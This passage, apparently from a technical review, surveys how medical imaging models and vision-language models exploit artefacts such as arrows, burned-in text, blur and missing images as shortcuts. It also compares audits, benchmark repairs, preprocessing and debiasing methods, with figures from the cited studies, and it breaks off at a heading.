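*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes SAE-Rad, a more elaborate version trained on the output of Rad-DINO, an image network for chest X-rays. SAE-Rad expanded 768 activations into 49,152 features, with about 14 active per image. Many corresponded to objects: pacemakers, brain stimulators, orthopaedic rods and screws, and piercings. One corresponded to radiographs stored with black and white reversed. In Zech's study, this kind of reversal distinguished a hospital's emergency department from its inpatient wards, so a model could use such a feature as a shortcut.

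The study does not describe a feature for blur or for letters, but this is only weak evidence that Rad-DINO ignores them. A language model wrote most of the feature descriptions from radiologists' reports on the ten images that activated each feature most, and such reports seldom mention the style of a letter. The features also left about 16% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that remainder could include a faint cue to sharpness.

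Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) examined MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes radiology reports, in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. A language model described each of 16,384 features, and the team scored how well each description predicted when its feature would be active, using F1 from 0 to 1. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. One of the highest-scoring features, at 0.96, concerned chest tubes being placed or removed. Another, at 0.93, represented the word "however" in a report.

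This method also favoured what reports mention. The team kept only the last of the 1,369 units into which MAIRA-2 divides each image, and the language model that named the features was given only text, so a feature for the letter R could easily have received a poor description or none.

The 2026 study by Wesp and colleagues covered 909,873 CT and MRI slices and two image networks. The named features described the type of scan, the plane of the slice, the anatomy and the patient's age or sex. However, the model that named them received the same information alongside the pictures, which probably influenced the names. Some versions of the autoencoder also rebuilt the activations of a network with random weights almost as accurately as those of the trained networks, although the random network's activations contained little meaning. Accurate rebuilding therefore does not show that the features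 are meaningful.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searches more directly for artefacts, in a pneumothorax classifier whose training data had a chest drain in every positive case. For each feature, an AI auditor receives the five training radiographs that activate it most, with the relevant patches highlighted. The auditor is told to judge only those patches, and its instructions list burned-in text, markers, image borders and positioning among the possible shortcuts. Because it names features from the images, it can identify artefacts that radiology reports don't mention.

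### Changing a feature

To show that an artefact affects an answer, researchers have to change the image or the activations. Abdulaal and colleagues changed two of SAE-Rad's features, one for pacemakers and one for an enlarged heart, and passed the altered activations to an image generator. Raising the pacemaker feature produced a radiograph with a pacemaker, and setting it to zero removed the device. The feature therefore represents pacemakers, but the test did not measure whether any diagnosis changed, so it does not show that a model uses the pacemaker as a shortcut.

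Bouzid and colleagues changed features inside MAIRA-2 while it wrote reports. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every step, then used a language model to compare the new report with the original. Strengthening a feature for pleural effusion could add an effusion to a report that had ruled one out. Most changes did not work as intended, though. Changing the most precise feature altered the intended content and nothing else in 11.3% of 7,906 reports. About 35% of reports did not change at all. When the team strengthened a feature for notifying doctors by telephone, a collapsed lung and a second effusion were added to one report.

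A change in the output after a feature edit does not by itself prove that the named concept caused it, because the edited direction may combine several concepts or the edit may push the activations outside the range that occurred in training. Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions would help separate these effects.

Pahde and colleagues brightened test radiographs of every class. The network trained with the planted shortcut became much less accurate, which showed that it relied on brightness. They then found the direction in its activations that corresponded to the extra brightness and removed it during prediction. When they removed it from every image, accuracy on unaltered radiographs was 0.72. When they removed it only from images where they detected the artefact, accuracy was 0.81 on unaltered radiographs and 0.76 on brightened ones. The lower accuracy on unaltered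 radiographs when they removed it from every image suggests that the direction also carried information the network needed. This is plausible because an enlarged heart makes more of the radiograph white.

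## Marked-up images in tests of vision-language models

Arrows in training images can teach a model a shortcut. They also distort test results, because a model may score higher on an image with an arrow than on a scan that nobody has examined yet. Many tests of vision-language models are multiple-choice exams built from teaching collections and journal quizzes, whose editors mark the findings on purpose.

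### How a mark gives away an answer

Suppose a question shows an abdominal CT slice and asks whether the diagnosis is a tumour of the pancreas, a kidney stone, a gallstone, an enlarged spleen or an infected appendix. Without an arrow, a model has to find the abnormality and identify it. If an arrow points at the pancreas, the model only has to recognise that organ, because each option involves a different one.

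A caliper on a lump rules out the answer "normal", and a printed size can be enough to answer a question whose options differ by size or stage. Text is the most direct clue of the three, for example when a panel title names the disease.

Marks can also mislead models. *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) added marks to medical images to help a model answer questions. Accuracy could rise, but the model sometimes answered "yes" because of a mark on an image without an abnormality, and it sometimes counted marks instead of kidneys. In *Your other Left!* (2025), markers placed on anatomical structures in CT slices gave only moderate gains on questions about relative position. The researchers concluded that the models relied more on general knowledge of anatomy than on the image. Measuring how much marks inflate a score therefore requires a paired edit test.

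### Six collections of exam questions

*MedQA-MM* audits 7,706 questions with 13,940 images from six collections: the AMBOSS question bank, the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge, the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and three research benchmarks (MMMU's health and medicine questions, MedThinkVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). A model that screened the images flagged manual markings or overlays on 4,970 (36%) and visible text on 5,645 (40%).

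Most of these marks give little away. To find the ones that do, the team ran a separate search in stages.

| Stage | Left |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini flags anything that might be a manual annotation | 2,605 |
| GPT-5.4 discards calipers, diagrams, graph elements, scanner overlays and ordinary figure text | 1,088 |
| GPT-5.4 keeps marks that point to the finding and that the question does not need | 856 |
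| The team samples cases for editing | 370 |
| Edited pairs pass the quality checks | 200 |

The second stage removed calipers, so the experiment measures the effect of arrows, circles, boxes and similar pointers only.

For each sampled image, a model located the mark and an image editor redrew the area around it in five versions. A program copied back only the pixels in the region to be repaired, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Another model then rejected versions with leftover strokes or new artefacts. Medical experts reviewed 46 of the edited images, judged 45 valid and had a minor concern about the other.

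### What happened when the arrows went

Sixteen configurations from four model families answered each question ten times with the mark and ten times without it. GPT-5.4 also judged whether each explanation used the mark. The last column below gives the share of replies judged to use the mark that were right with it and wrong without it.

| Model | Change in accuracy after removal (points) | Replies using the mark that turned from right to wrong |
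|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.40 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | −1.50 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.20 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −3.75 | 13.4% |

Three of these models lost 3 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, or six to eight questions out of 200. Others lost almost nothing, even though they noticed the marks. The two MedGemma configurations used the mark in 41% of their explanations, but their average accuracy rose slightly when the mark was removed, so a model can mention an arrow in its explanation and still base its answer on something else.

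The losses follow no obvious pattern. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55 points, while the larger and smaller models in the same family each lost less than half a point. With only 200 questions, some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

The last column probably overstates the harm, because it counts only switches from right to wrong. In the Qwen3.5 family, 5.6% of all replies used the mark and turned from right to wrong, but average accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, so at least 3.8% of replies must have turned from wrong to right. Many of the switches in both directions are presumably ordinary variation between a model's ten answers to the same question.

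The loss averaged about 1.1 points across all 16 configurations. The 856 strongly marked cases are about 11% of the 7,706 questions, so the marks would add roughly 0.1 points to an average model's score on the whole collection and 0.4 points to the most affected model's score.

These estimates could be too low. They leave out calipers, and 170 of the 370 sampled cases did not yield a usable pair. Those cases may include the largest marks or marks drawn over the finding. The repaired patch might also still draw attention to the right place, and the team reports no control edit that would show this. Arrows could also matter more in a test that required the image, because a model that already gets the answer from the wording gains nothing from an arrow.

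### Text that names the answer

Visible text was a rarer problem. Of 4,122 questions whose images contained text, 172 had text that overlapped with the correct answer. GPT-5.4 classified the text as revealing or strongly suggesting the answer in 65 of those 172. Editing the image could repair only 15 of the 65 questions, and 14 of those repairs passed a further check, also run by a model.

The other 50 are harder to fix because the text is often part of the evidence. If a question asks the reader to interpret a labelled chart, removing the labels makes the question unanswerable, so *MedQA-MM* recommends dropping or redesigning it. The same applies to treatment devices that give the answer away, such as tubes, coils and surgical hardware. *MedQA-MM* confirmed this problem in nine of 1,347 candidate cases and called another 48 borderline. It recommends exclusion because erasing a device would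 change the medical content of the scan.

The repairable set was too small to compare accuracy before and after repair. But the 65 questions make up 0.8% of the collection, so the text could add at most 0.8 points to a model's score.

### Questions that do not need the image

The wording of the questions had a much larger effect than the marks. The team gave 13 configurations of open models different parts of each question.

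| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.63% |
| Question and options, no image | 53.96% |
| Image and options, no question | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Guessing at random | 22.13% |

In the paper's summary figures, adding the image raised the models' scores by 8.7 points over text alone. The exact gain is uncertain, because the 13 open models in the paper's model-by-model table average 52.4% with all inputs and 46.5% without the image, a difference of only about 6 points. The summary figures and the table evidently cover different sets of runs. In both cases, the models get most of their score from the text, and the image adds between 6 and 9 points.

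Part of that score reflects legitimate knowledge. A question may describe symptoms and blood results that point to one disease, and a doctor could often answer it without the scan too. Such a question is a problem only when someone treats the score as a measure of how well a model reads images.

Exam questions also contain clues unrelated to medicine. The correct option is often longer and more precise than the wrong ones. When the team lengthened one or two wrong options in 306 questions, average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, about six times the loss from removing arrows. A small text-only model trained on similar questions answered 53.75% of held-out questions correctly, and 87.8% of those from AMBOSS.

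The team then assembled 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, by filtering or repairing items with known clues. Accuracy without the image fell to 5.2%, far below chance, so the selection must have favoured questions that models tend to get wrong from the text. With all inputs supplied, the models reached only 26.6%. In a separate review of 70 errors, medical experts attributed 29 to faults in the question or the data, so some of the difficulty comes from faulty items.

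### Answers to questions about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that models can describe images they were not given. They asked 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro had to give a diagnosis from a missing medical image, it named a disease far more often than it reported a normal result.

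The researchers also ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio doesn't correct for guessing. On yes-or-no questions such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, a model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them would keep 67% of its accuracy.

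The published counts for MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, avoid this problem. Asadi and colleagues also used them to filter the benchmark, removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image.

| Model | Without images | With images | With images, after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
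| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |

All three models scored far above chance (20%) without images, but they also used the images. Adding images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 39.9 points, which is more than its accuracy without them. This contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images in every case.

The filter removed 74% of the questions, but not all of these were necessarily answerable from the text. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on an average of 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and the filter would remove those questions. Asadi and colleagues caution that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

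They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays, with the images removed. On hidden test questions, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. This is strong evidence that the questions contain patterns that give the answers away, but weaker evidence that other models exploit them, since the text-only model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of questions of the same kind.

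GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was omitted without comment. Benchmark builders who ask models to guess may underestimate how many questions models can answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image exists, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this by examining the model's internals.

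### Hiding or erasing the evidence

Removing the whole image shows whether a model needs it, but not whether the model uses the right part. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHOVIR* for models that write chest X-ray reports. They hid selected regions of images from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, two collections in which boxes mark where each finding appears. They call it a direct shortcut when a report still mentions a finding whose region is hidden, and a contextual shortcut when a model misses a finding because a different disease nearby is hidden.

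Eight models differed widely in how often they took either kind, and results also varied between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports did not necessarily rely most on the correct regions, so a high report score is poor evidence that each statement came from the image.

Both definitions could include some reasonable behaviour. Signs of a disease can extend beyond its box, as when fluid in one part of the chest shifts the heart. A radiologist may also become more confident in one finding after seeing another that often accompanies it. The hidden region is itself an artefact, and its position may suggest where a finding was.

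In *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026), researchers masked one portion of a chest CT scan at a time and compared the model's new report with the original. Masking the third portion from the bottom removed the finding of an enlarged heart from 39.5% of the reports that had correctly included it. When the model reread the unchanged scan as a control, 0.4% of those reports lost the finding, so the masking caused nearly all of the change.

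In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026), MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and three other models reported no abnormal findings when given a completely blank X-ray, while MedVersa and four others invented some.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems by replacing each radiograph with another patient's. Four of the systems used the image, and these changed 48 to 60% of their correct answers when the new radiograph had the opposite label. They also changed 18 to 26% when the label was the same, so some of the changes had nothing to do with the disease. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. A text-only model scored 91.8% on one group of questions because the correct answer was always "yes" and the model nearly always answered "yes".

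### Erasing a lesion with a matched control

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) made the most careful of these edits in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They erased 219 lesions from colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images by inpainting. For each lesion, they also made a control image by using the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere, leaving the lesion intact. They then asked the models a question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

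Their measure is the share of erased images on which the model answers "absent" or refers the case to a person, minus the same share for the control images. The score is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer or that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit, and 1 for a model that relies entirely on the lesion.

Nine commercial models answered correctly on 83 to 89% of the original lesion images but still reported the lesion on 41 to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. Their scores on the measure ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Poor erasures explain only some of these errors, because the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on the 20 of 36 images that specialists accepted as properly erased.

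Overlaid markings may have contributed. The breast ultrasound images come from BUSI, where some images have calipers around the lesion. The inpainting covered the lesion and a five-pixel margin, so parts of a caliper could have remained and indicated that something had been there. Repeating the test on only the BUSI images that have no calipers would show whether this happened.

None of the nine models reported a finding on a plain grey image. This is compatible with the results from *Mirage*, in which the models received no image. Apparently a model can recognise that an image is blank and still invent one when it receives none.

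Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on erased and control images. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, a large improvement. But it did no better than the original model on 103 real pairs of colonoscopy frames from the same patients, with and without a polyp. The improvement on edited images evidently did not carry over to unedited ones, which is also a reason for caution about the edited pairs in MedQA-MM.

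### When a mark belongs in the question

An arrow is legitimate when the question depends on it. If a scan shows a cyst, a stone and a tumour, a model can't answer "What does the arrow indicate?" without the arrow. But if the question asks whether the scan is abnormal, or what the diagnosis is, the same arrow shows the model where to look, and finding the abnormality is part of what the question is supposed to test.

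*MedQA-MM* judges validity separately for each question. A mark may be useful in software that helps a doctor who has already circled a region, but invalid in a test of whether a model can find the region unaided. The paper advises removing calipers if the examinee is not meant to know the size, and otherwise stating the size in the question so that everyone who interprets the score can see what help was given.

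A benchmark could also include each image both with and without its arrow. The score with the arrow would measure whether a model can identify a finding that has been pointed out, and the score without it would measure whether the model can both find and identify it.

The instructions for writing questions in *OpenMedReason* (2026) allow the text to mention an arrow or circle only when the question is about interpreting that mark. This prevents some careless questions, but the rule covers only the text, so an arrow left in the image would still point to the finding in every other kind of question.

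Deciding whether a mark is essential takes medical judgement. In the MedQA-MM audit, GPT-5.4 made most of these decisions and was also one of the models evaluated. The team acknowledges that models made or screened many of the audit's judgements, that model-written edits can change more than the intended clue, and that experts reviewed only samples. All 46 marks that the experts examined plausibly helped with the answer, but GPT-5.4 had already selected those marks as clues. It had set aside 232 of the 1,088 manual annotations at that stage, and the experts' review does not show how many of those also gave the answer away.

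## Curation and preprocessing choices compared

Each choice a dataset builder makes between collecting images and releasing a model changes which features can predict the label. Most of these choices also involve discarding images, losing clinical information or using experts' time.

### Selecting the images

Taking diseased and healthy images from the same hospitals and months removes many differences between the groups, including ones nobody has noticed. This usually makes the dataset smaller, so developers are tempted to add images from elsewhere.

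Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, tested whether adding images helps. They trained DenseNet-121 to recognise nine conditions on 28,673 chest radiographs from a hospital in Shenzhen, then trained it again with 179,919 more from CheXpert. On new Shenzhen images, the larger training set lowered the AUC for four conditions and did not significantly change it for the other five. On images from the Spanish PadChest collection, it raised the AUC for three conditions and lowered it for three. The AUC for nodules fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Luo and colleagues suggest that CheXpert, which has older patients and labels that a program extracted from written reports, dominated the training.

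Radiologists should also check a sample of the images for shortcuts. In the 2024 conference abstract *Dataset Examination by Radiologists Reduces Learning Shortcut Bias by AI*, Sarkar, Bajwa and Saraon reported that radiologists spotted shortcuts in early COVID-19 datasets more often than data scientists did (p = 0.039). One shortcut in these datasets was bone development, which reveals a patient's age. The result is preliminary, and the abstract does not give the two groups' detection rates.

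### Rejecting poor images

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, free software that checks and standardises chest radiographs. The team developed and tested it on images from 39 centres in seven countries. Its quality check detected 34.0% of the poor images and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the others. Most of the images it missed had scratches or pixel drop-out (missing points in the picture), which were common in one COVID-19 collection. When the team left out images with these faults, it detected all the remaining poor ones, including blurred, low-contrast and over-sharpened radiographs.

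The check therefore seems reliable for blur, but the 100% figure leaves out the faults it had already failed to detect. Someone with a new collection does not know in advance which faults it contains.

False alarms are also a problem. If 100 of 2,000 radiographs were poor, the check would flag 34 of them and about 63 good images at the published rates, so deleting everything it flagged would remove nearly twice as many good images as bad ones. AutoQC can instead mark images for a person to review, which is safer.

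Rejecting images also changes which patients remain in a dataset. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, note that portable machines produce images of different quality, and that most of the portable images in their dataset showed COVID-19 or another pneumonia. A strict quality filter would probably remove more patients from those groups than from the healthy one. In breast ultrasound, the BUSClean software of Bunnell and colleagues marks a scan as invalid if more than 75% of it is nearly black. This rule catches empty frames and machine faults, but the team warns that it may also reject a scan filled by a large dark lesion.

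It makes sense to reject files that do not show the intended anatomy. The case for rejecting readable but blurred images is weaker, particularly in the test set, because clinics will produce such images too. If blurred images stay in the training data, a model can learn to use blur as a shortcut, but rejecting the visibly blurred ones would not remove the small differences in sharpness that a network can detect. Either way, dataset builders should count the rejected images separately for each label.

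### Reading the text before deleting it

Medical images usually come in the DICOM format, which stores information such as the date and type of scan alongside the picture. Selby and colleagues checked one DICOM field for the projection, the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the patient. Only 12,580 of 22,274 files (56.5%) listed the projection in that field, and 364 of those entries would have mislabelled a side view as frontal. Someone balancing a dataset by projection therefore cannot rely on this field alone.

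Text in the picture can fill some of the gaps, so it is worth extracting before erasing. BUSClean reads the text on a breast ultrasound image and searches it for standard phrases, such as the side of the breast and the distance from the nipple. It also looks for calipers, coloured blood flow and other special scan modes. The team tested it on 430 images from Hawaii and on the 780 images of BUSI, a public dataset from Egypt.

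| What BUSClean looked for | Sensitivity, Hawaii | Specificity, Hawaii | Sensitivity, BUSI | Specificity, BUSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the breast | 99.2% | 98.2% | – | – |
| Distance from the nipple | 96.7% | 98.7% | – | – |
| Any text | – | – | 88.6% | 98.3% |
| Special scan modes | 100% | 99.5% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| Calipers | 96.7% | 93.3% | 43.3% | 93.3% |
| Calipers, after adapting the program | – | – | 92.1% | 92.3% |

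Without adaptation, the program would have left calipers on 72 of the 127 BUSI images that had them. Dotted lines joined these calipers, so the program merged each line and its markers into one object, too large to count as a caliper. Bunnell and colleagues then added a step that detects lines, but they designed it after inspecting the failures on BUSI and tested it on the same images, so 92.1% is probably too high an estimate for a third collection. The Hawaiian images came only from women whose results were negative, benign or probably benign, so the rates there may not apply to images of cancer.

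The extracted text can identify scans of the armpit, or scans taken after a biopsy that left a metal clip, which a lesion detector might mistake for disease. It can also supply the lesion's size, so that developers can report performance separately for small lesions. For the study of shortcuts, its main benefit is that the dataset's builder still knows which images had which marks and can check whether the marks were linked to the label. The text should stay out of the model's input, where it could reintroduce the shortcut.

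### Removing the marks

AutoQC removed all text and annotations from 88.5% of the radiographs, and another 8.9% had none. It removed only some of the marks from 2.3% and none from 0.4%, so it fully cleaned about 97% of the images that had any. In 0.47%, it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as a mark and painted over part of the lungs. At these rates, 100,000 radiographs would include about 2,700 with leftover marks and 470 with altered lungs. A model could still use the leftover marks as a shortcut if most came from one hospital with an unusual style of lettering.

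To measure the benefit of removing text, Selby and colleagues trained models to recognise the projection from the original images, images with the text filled in, and images with the text under black boxes. The model trained on the original images was significantly less accurate when the text was removed, so it had been relying on the lettering. The models trained without text did well on images with and without it.

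Processing took about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors and one graphics chip. At that rate, processing 100,000 images one after another would take about 20 days. In ultrasound images, where marks lie on the tissue, the fetal and thyroid experiments suggest also checking for traces left by removing the marks. For journal figures, dataset builders also have to separate the panels and their captions.

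### Cropping and lung segmentation

Removing blank borders is the mildest form of cropping. AutoQC cropped 57.2% of 7,556 radiographs, and the team found no case in which it cut too much. Cropping an image before shrinking it also leaves more pixels for the lungs, so less detail is lost.

Segmentation goes further and removes everything outside the lungs. Teixeira and colleagues trained a network to outline the lungs and corrected poor outlines by hand. They blacked out the rest of each image, cropped it to the lungs and resized it to 300 by 300 pixels. Their 2,678 radiographs came from eight sources and showed COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy lungs.

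After segmentation, the best F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.83 for COVID-19 and from 0.91 to 0.89 for other pneumonia. The models trained on full images may have scored higher partly by using annotations, since their heat maps emphasised the upper corners, where most annotations sit. Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the words "AP Portable", which mark a bedside image, served as a shortcut.

They also trained networks to identify the source of each image. The F1 score was 0.93 on full images and 0.78 on segmented ones, so segmentation removed some cues to the source but left many. After segmentation, the networks still recognised images from the RSNA collection, which supplied most of the healthy patients, with a score of 0.91. Part of that score may reflect health rather than artefacts, because a network that recognises healthy lungs can guess that an image came from RSNA.

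Masking out everything but the lungs does not change sharpness inside them, so a model can still use sharpness as a cue. Resizing all images to the same dimensions reduces differences in sharpness but may not remove them.

Lung segmentation is a poor choice for a model that must detect an enlarged heart, a broken rib or fluid around the lungs, because it removes most of the evidence. The mask's outline can also reveal the diagnosis, as it did in the glaucoma test. For most datasets, lung masks are more useful for testing a model than for preparing its training images.

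### Shortcuts that preprocessing creates

Cropping can itself create a shortcut. Lin and colleagues showed this with a network that outlines skin lesions in photographs. Photographers usually put the lesion in the centre, and dataset builders often crop around it, so the edges of an image almost always show healthy skin.

A convolutional network processes each pixel together with its neighbours. Pixels at the edge of the image lack some neighbours, so the software commonly fills in zeros, a practice called zero padding. The zeros leave a recognisable pattern in the network's activations that marks pixels near the edge. In training, these pixels nearly always belong to the background, so the network learns to label them as background whatever they show.

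Lin and colleagues cut each image into four quarters and kept one at random, which left many lesions touching the edge. A network trained on ordinary images outlined lesions less accurately towards the border, while one trained on the random quarters performed about equally well everywhere. Random cropping takes almost no effort, yet Lin and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 15% of papers on outlining skin lesions since 2014 had used it.

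The same conditions occur in radiology images, although the experiment did not use them. Bunnell and colleagues report that sonographers tend to centre breast lesions in the frame. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, do not use zero padding, but they receive the position of each image patch directly. Lin and colleagues think this could produce a similar shortcut, but they did not test it.

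Preprocessing can also create differences in sharpness. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) used radiographs of patients with acute respiratory failure to imitate a dataset processed with two different noise filters. Both were Gaussian blurs, with widths of 0.4 and 0.5. If those widths are in pixels, a line one pixel wide would keep about 92% of its contrast under the first filter and 79% under the second.

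A network could tell the two filters apart with an AUC of 0.98. The team then applied one filter to all the training images with heart failure and the other to the rest. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.53 for heart failure on test images where the filter was unrelated to the disease, compared with 0.82 for a model trained without this link. Using the same settings for every source would avoid such a shortcut only if the images had not already gone through different software before the dataset builder received them.

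### Training against a known shortcut

If a shortcut remains in the images, developers can change how the model learns from them. Müller and Berens (2026) benchmarked the main methods for doing this on chest radiographs from CheXpert and on cross-sectional eye scans. In the chest radiographs, the confound was the patient's sex. They chose the training images so that 95% were either men with fluid around the lungs or women without it. In the eye scans, the confound was a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail to imitate a scanner artefact.

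The simplest method is rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often. With a 95% link, each rare image appears about 19 times as often as it otherwise would, relative to the common ones. Other methods change the objective. Feature disentanglement divides the network's internal summary of an image into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confound, and minimises

classification loss + λ·D(z₁, z₂),

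where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Müller and Berens tried several versions of D, including distance correlation and mutual information. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to read the confound from the summary while the main network learns to make it fail.

The table shows the AUC for the disease on test images in which the link was reversed, and the training time on the chest radiographs.

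| Method | Chest radiographs | Eye scans | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing, but on the chest radiographs rebalancing alone did equally well, within the variation between training runs. The combination did better on the eye scans, although the score for rebalancing varied by about 0.09 between runs. The combination also removed more of the confound from the summary, z₁. On the chest radiographs, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from z₁ with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination,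 compared with 50% for guessing.

All these methods require a label for the confound on every image, so they cannot remove a shortcut that nobody has identified. They also helped less when the confound was more weakly linked to the diagnosis in the training data.

Jabbour and colleagues instead used pre-training. They first trained a network on public chest radiographs, then on pneumonia, a related task in which the filter had no link to the label. They then froze all the layers except the last and trained that one to recognise heart failure on the images with the filter shortcut. The last layer can only recombine features that the network has already learned, and detecting the filter would not have helped in the earlier training.

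| Filter widths | AUC for telling the filters apart | Heart failure AUC, ordinary training | Heart failure AUC, pre-training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The method recovered all of the lost performance for the shortcut that was hardest to detect, but only part of it for the other two. The middle row is odd because Gaussian filters 0.1 and 0.2 pixels wide barely change an image. The network may have detected a side effect such as rounding, or the paper may list the wrong widths. The sizes of the gains are also uncertain, because the paper's significance tests show a clear gain only for the first row, which conflicts with its confidence intervals.

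The method also needs a second task free of the shortcut. The benefit shrank when the team linked the filter to pneumonia as well, and nearly disappeared for the two easier shortcuts when that link was strong.

### Marking the lesion instead of labelling the image

A yes-or-no label does not show where in the image the evidence is. Luo and colleagues therefore also trained a detector on boxes that radiologists had drawn around each lesion, and compared it with the model trained on labels alone. On new images from the same hospital, the two models' AUCs did not differ significantly when they were trained on at least 40% of the training data. The table shows the models' AUCs on PadChest for the four conditions where they differed significantly.

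| Condition | Trained on labels | Trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Nodule | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Mass | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The label-trained model had scored 0.93 for fractures at its own hospital, so it had apparently learned something there that did not carry over to the Spanish PadChest data. A detector trained on only a fifth of the bounding boxes still scored 0.74 for fractures on PadChest.

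Besides the change in annotation, the detector used a different type of network and larger images (768 by 768 pixels, compared with 512 by 512), which should help with small findings. Higher resolution alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.23, since it mostly added around 0.01 in other chest X-ray experiments. Training the same network at the same image size with and without boxes would isolate the effect of the boxes. Luo and colleagues point out that the detector still did worse at other hospitals than at its own, so it probably learned some shortcuts too.

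The main drawback is the labour, since two radiologists annotated each image and a third settled disagreements about the boxes. *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* found that less experienced staff could mark simple structures satisfactorily, but complex ones needed experts. Trained assistants could therefore probably record letters and other obvious marks, leaving the lesions to radiologists. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) used non-experts to label chest drains on some of the CheXpert images with pneumothorax.

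### Documenting the choices

Other researchers can check for shortcuts only if they know where the images came from and what the dataset's builders did to them. Structured dataset cards can record this. RSNA's *Dataset 1 (DS1)* (2026), for example, is a standard-format description of the Shenzhen collection used by Luo and colleagues, with a link to the paper and codes from medical vocabularies.

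For artefacts, the most useful entries would be the number of images with each mark for each label and hospital, the number of images rejected for each label, and the software and settings used for each edit. The builder should also keep the original files. They take up storage, but without them nobody can run a paired edit test or undo a faulty inpainting.

### Fixing the data or fixing the algorithm

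The argument for fixing the data is that every model trained on it benefits. Matching patients by hospital and date also removes cues that nobody has identified, which disentanglement cannot do. In the benchmark, rebalancing took two minutes and did as well on chest radiographs as much slower methods.

Changing the training keeps the images intact, including the clinical context that a lung mask would remove. It can also address properties such as sharpness, which a developer cannot remove without altering the evidence. It may be the only option for someone who has a finished dataset and cannot collect another.

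What matters most is how strongly the artefact is linked to the label. If the two always coincide, as when every COVID-19 image comes from one source and every healthy image from another, rebalancing fails because there are no rare combinations to repeat, and disentanglement has no examples that separate the two. The developer then needs outside information, such as boxes around the lesions, a related task without the shortcut, or images of healthy patients from the COVID-19 source. Adapting a finished model to a new hospital may not help either, because the model may never have learned the signs of disease, as Lin and colleagues point out.

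It is therefore better to fix the selection of images first, and to use training methods for the known confounds that remain.

### A checking procedure, with an invented example

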